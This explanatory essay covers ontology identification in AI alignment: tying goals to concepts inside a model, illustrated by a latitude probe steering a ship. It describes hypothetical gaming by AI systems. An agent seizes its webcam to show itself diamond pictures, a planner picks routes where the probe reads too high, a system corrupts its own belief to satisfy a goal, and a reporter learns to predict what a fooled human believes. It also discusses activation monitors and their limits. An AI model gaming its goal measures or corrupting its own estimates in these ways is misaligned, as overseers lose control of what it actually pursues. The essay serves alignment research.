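If researchers had a latitude probe that kept working across prompts, layers and rounds of training, they could try to use it to set a goal. For example, they might tell a ship-steering AI system to stay north of 60 degrees, and define "north of 60 degrees" by the probe's reading of the system's activations. The goal would then refer directly to a quantity in the system's model of the world. Linking a goal to such a quantity, and keeping the link as the model changes, is the problem of ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains, such as atoms, ships or latitudes.

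### The diamond maximizer

The standard example is the problem of building an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power, which removes many practical difficulties.

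The programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it inside the agent's model.

The second problem is easiest to see with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. One of these programs might simulate every atom in the agent's surroundings, but no general method exists for finding the diamonds in that simulation. The programmers understand only the program's output, which predicts what the agent's webcam will show. They could give the agent the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds, but then it could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures without making any diamonds.

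Arbital therefore considers a second agent, whose hypotheses all have a form the programmers know. Each hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms, and each atom has a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the goal is to maximize the number of type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons, and would still count the same objects as diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. The agent can't take the step, because none of its hypotheses contain protons. Its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe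 outside the simulation and would place no value on real diamonds.

A commenter on the article objects that the example creates the problem by tempting people to define diamond by hand. If an agent learns what a word refers to from experience, the same method should work again after the agent adopts a better theory. Probes partly support this objection, since researchers fit them to whatever the network has learned and can refit them after it changes.

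But refitting requires labelled examples, and labelling them means answering questions that the original goal left open. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Latitude raises a similar question because it can be measured either as an angle from the Earth's centre or as the angle between the local vertical and the plane of the equator. These are the same on a perfect sphere, but the Earth is slightly flattened, so the two versions of the line at 60 degrees north are about 18 kilometres apart. An agent that had originally modelled the Earth as a sphere would have to choose between them.

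Arbital also predicts that an agent will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The problem is therefore relevant to language models, whose internal directions can rotate during further training even though the facts stay the same.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a procedure for translating a goal. One of the motivating examples is a physical quantity. An agent has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

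The procedure applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The goal is a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to every state of the old model.

The aim is to find a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. De Blanc looks for $\phi$ together with a map $\psi$ in the other direction, and asks for two kinds of agreement:

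1. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction.
2. A state and its translation should lead to the same observations.

The best pair of maps makes the total disagreement as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

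Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map the procedure found. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square.

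| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first goal carries over as hoped. The second goal shows that the procedure also introduces value judgements, because nobody decided that the middle square should be half as good as the second square.

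De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same and that both models are available as complete tables, which nobody has for a language model.

Still, the first kind of agreement suggests a test for probes. If a text says that a ship has sailed five degrees north, the probe's latitude reading should rise by five degrees. A probe that only detects whether a place is in the tropics would fail. Most studies of place check a probe only against a list of fixed locations. The orbit study also shows that a network can predict well without a recognisable law of motion.

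### Why the concepts may already be there

A probe can only find a concept that the system has learned, but there is reason to expect capable agents to have learned a good deal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent observes in full. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random. For any action and any two states, the probability $p$ that the action leads from the first state to the second stays constant. The goals consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times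 the best possible chance. One can then estimate each $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and 0.05 when $n$ is 201.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to make a choice. For example, a lever might sometimes open a door. The agent can press button A and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 pulls, or press button B and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. A capable agent will press B when $k$ is small and A when $k$ is large. If it switches from B to A near $k = 30$, we can infer from its choices alone that the lever works about 30% of the time.

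Richens and colleagues also show that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. They constructed an agent that achieves all such goals as well as possible, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. For agents with longer goals, the result seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions. In simulated environments with 20 states, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

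The theorem falls short of what a latitude goal needs. Richens and colleagues recover the agent's model from its choices, using a list of states they already have. They don't show that the activations contain a readable direction for any quantity, and they point out that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent uses its model. The agent's estimates for rare events may also be poor. Relatedly, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires a model to capture only the properties that matter for its intended use.

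*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as $\delta$ is below 0.5. In this version, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goal concerns the real state and the agent sees only observations. If the goals concern observations instead, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent models diamonds if its training rewards only pictures of diamonds.

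### Natural abstractions and retargeting

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that different learning systems will tend to form the same high-level concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a tree. Examining one tree reveals something about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. Latitude is also a good candidate for such a concept, because tracking it would help with many predictions. It determines the height of the noon sun and the length of each day, and it strongly affects climate.

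But two systems can learn the same pattern and divide it into different variables. Othello-GPT stores whether a disc belongs to the current player, not whether it is black. The Manhattan network steers by the direction of the destination relative to the taxi. In both cases, calculating the human variable from the network's requires another piece of information, such as whose turn it is. A June 2026 post, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, also finds big gaps in the research on natural abstractions and criticises the examples used to connect its mathematics to real concepts.

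If the right concept does exist inside a system, Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a direct way to use it, called "retargeting the search":

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended goal.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Connect the search process to the concept.

The method is attractive because researchers would set the goal directly, instead of training the system towards it and hoping it learns the intended one. Wentworth expects that they would usually have to build the target from several of the system's concepts and repeat the procedure during training. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target could also stop working if the system's concepts changed.

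The method also requires a search process that can work towards different goals. One commenter doubts that AI systems will have one, because specialised shortcuts are faster than search. If a system considers only ten plans, most of its behaviour depends on whatever produced those ten. Another commenter says that the chess program Stockfish's methods for judging who is winning would be of little use if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. Wentworth adds that people take on new tasks at work all the time.

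Setting the Manhattan network's compass to a chosen bearing was a very small example of changing a target, though the compass is not a general search process. It contains only a direction, so researchers could not have used it to keep the taxi north of a particular street.

### The pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge

*The Pointers Problem* also gives reasons for doubt. What people value depends mostly on things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than on what they see or hear. They want the stranger to actually be happy, not just to believe it. But the things they infer are defined within their own model of the world, and may correspond to nothing in an AI system's model or in reality. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but the goal may have no meaning in a better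 model.

Latitude is much easier than happiness in this respect, because it exists and has an exact definition. But a system can still pursue someone's estimate of a quantity instead of the quantity itself. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice mass killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people want killings to stay out of the news.

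The Alignment Research Center's December 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* raised a similar worry about training a readout. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Researchers train a second network, the reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training answers come from people who have seen the video. A reporter could get these answers right either by extracting the system's own information about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers if a thief fools the camera, but people would label that case wrongly, so more training data of the same kind can't separate them.

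A latitude probe has the same ambiguity. If the labels come from a ship's satellite receiver, the probe may learn to read the ship's latitude or the number on the receiver's display. Both fit the training data perfectly as long as the receiver works. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's beliefs, but the network may already encode what people would say. The direction for truth reversed during conversations with Gemma 3, which shows that a readout can follow what counts as true in the conversation.

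### A ship told to stay north of 60 degrees

Suppose the ship's planning system compares possible positions, and a probe reads the latitude of each from its activations. For places like those in the training data, the true latitude is on average equal to the reading, whatever the reading is. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the reading is $r$, the chance that the true latitude $L$ is above 60 is

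$$P(L > 60 \mid r) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-60}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Reading | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being north of 60 degrees | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

Choosing positions with high readings makes the ship safer here. This remains true even if the planner picks the highest reading out of thousands, as long as the positions are a fair sample of the kind the probe was fitted to. An owner worried about errors can require a reading of 64.

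Now suppose the probe averages two signals in the activations: the latitude the network has computed for the position and an estimate of latitude based on the local climate. In the training data the two typically differ by 4 degrees, which produces the typical error of 2 degrees. At sea they can differ by much more, because the coast of Norway is unusually warm for its latitude and the coast of Labrador is unusually cold. The contrast between these coasts is real, although the numbers below are invented.

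| Position | Latitude worked out | Latitude suggested by climate | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off western Norway | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| Off Labrador | 54 | 72 | 63 |

The ship would reject the first position even though it is far enough north, and accept the second even though it is 6 degrees too far south. By the formula above, a reading of 63 should have meant a 93% chance of being north of the line.

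A ship could reach such a position by accident, but a planner will look for one if southern routes use less fuel. It will prefer the southernmost route that still passes the test, and the only southern positions that pass are those where the reading is too high. Comparing more routes makes the planner more likely to find one, and a higher threshold helps only until it finds a larger error. Wentworth's AI with the pictures goes wrong in the same way, by favouring whatever biases the estimate.

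Researchers could add Labrador to the training data, or reject positions whose activations look unusual. The second safeguard would work in this example because the two signals differ by 18 degrees off Labrador, 4.5 times the typical difference. That safeguard would also keep the ship away from much of the Norwegian coast.

An error of 2 degrees is optimistic for current probes. The probes on Llama-2-7B had a median error of 758 kilometres, which is nearly 7 degrees if all of it lay in the north–south direction. Those probes also failed on continents missing from their training data, so a planner could get unreliable estimates just by considering a part of the world that the data didn't cover.

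### Believing that the ship is in the north

Even a perfect probe would read only the system's estimate of the ship's latitude. If the receiver is faulty, the ship may be at 55 degrees while the system encodes 62, and the probe will correctly report 62. A goal defined by this encoding can therefore be satisfied while the ship is in the wrong place. The system could also satisfy the goal deliberately by changing its estimate instead of the ship's position.

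Whether the system has a reason to do so depends on which encoding the goal scores. The goal could score the latitude that the system will encode after carrying out a plan, or it could score where the system's present model predicts the ship will actually be.

| Plan | Predicted position | Predicted later belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sail north | 62 | 62 |
| Stay at 55 degrees and rely on a receiver that reads too high | 55 | 62 |

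The second plan succeeds if the goal scores later beliefs but fails if the goal scores the predicted position. Scoring the predicted position is better because it removes the incentive to corrupt the belief, though an unintended error could still send the ship to the wrong place, as it could under a human captain.

To tie a goal to the ship's latitude, researchers would have to find where the system encodes the latitude it predicts for the ship under each plan, and distinguish that from the latitude it expects its instruments to show. The studies of place in language models have not looked for either. The street test in the Manhattan network comes closer, because it read out a predicted position.

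### What an anchor needs

Researchers could tie a goal to an encoding in two ways. They could use a probe outside the planning process to read the latitude for each plan and reject any plan with a reading below 60. Or they could connect the goal to the encoding inside the network, as Wentworth proposes. The first method requires the latitude to be decodable and the probe to stay accurate for every plan the system might consider. It doesn't require the network to use the encoding, but an unused encoding may drift during further training without affecting performance. The second method does require the network to use it, and its planning must causally depend on the encoding.

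Both also depend on whether the network encodes more than what is written in its input. If the input includes a log entry of 20 degrees for a tank, a probe can read that number from the activations. But the goal may then be tied to the log, which has the same role as the picture of a diamond, rather than to the tank.

| Quantity | Decodable | Beyond the input | Causally used | Main obstacle to using it as an anchor |
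|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of discs in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited to one game |
| Taxi's intersection (random-walk network) | Yes | Very likely | Yes | Less reliable on unusual rides |
| Country or state of a city | Yes | Not tested separately | Yes | Too coarse for a goal about a line of latitude |
| Latitude and longitude | Yes | Yes compared with spelling, less clear compared with entity vectors | Weak evidence | Large errors, and failure on new continents |
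| Year of birth | Yes | Not tested | Fairly good evidence | Edits also change answers about other quantities |
| Lengths and masses in a prompt | Yes | The prompt states them | Yes, but mostly as separate numbers and units | May follow the statement and not the object |
| Size and weight of familiar objects | Mostly as rankings | Unclear | Little evidence | No physical units |
| Force on a planet | In some small networks | Unclear | Not tested | May depend on the shape of the orbit |

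The representations of disc ownership and the taxi's intersection come closest to something a goal could be tied to, but they belong to small networks trained on one task each, where researchers know the true state exactly. Nobody has tracked a direction that represents places or dates through the training of a large model, so it's unclear how long a goal would stay tied to one.

A goal might be easier to tie to a category than to a coordinate. Language models more clearly use a city's country than its latitude, so a goal such as "stay out of Norwegian waters" could be easier to specify than "stay north of 60 degrees". But the tests used cities, so they don't show whether the same encoding covers the sea off the coast or would change if the legal boundary did.

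### Monitoring in current practice

AI companies already use internal activations to monitor their models, which is less demanding than using them to set goals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for reading internal activity are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for the work is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people reading their output may miss more.

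*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped in audits of Claude Opus 4.6, where the researchers checked the findings with other methods. Such a tool could describe a ship's encoded position without a latitude probe, but people would still have to check whether the description was right.

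Retargeting would require a much more detailed understanding of a model than monitoring does, and some of the largest research teams have moved away from seeking that understanding. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to fully understand networks towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

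On the ship, a monitor could alert the crew whenever the encoded latitude fell below 60 degrees, and the crew could check the position with a second receiver. An error of 2 degrees would cause some false alarms and some missed cases. But if the planner didn't use the probe's reading to choose routes, errors in the reading wouldn't steer it toward places where the reading is too high.
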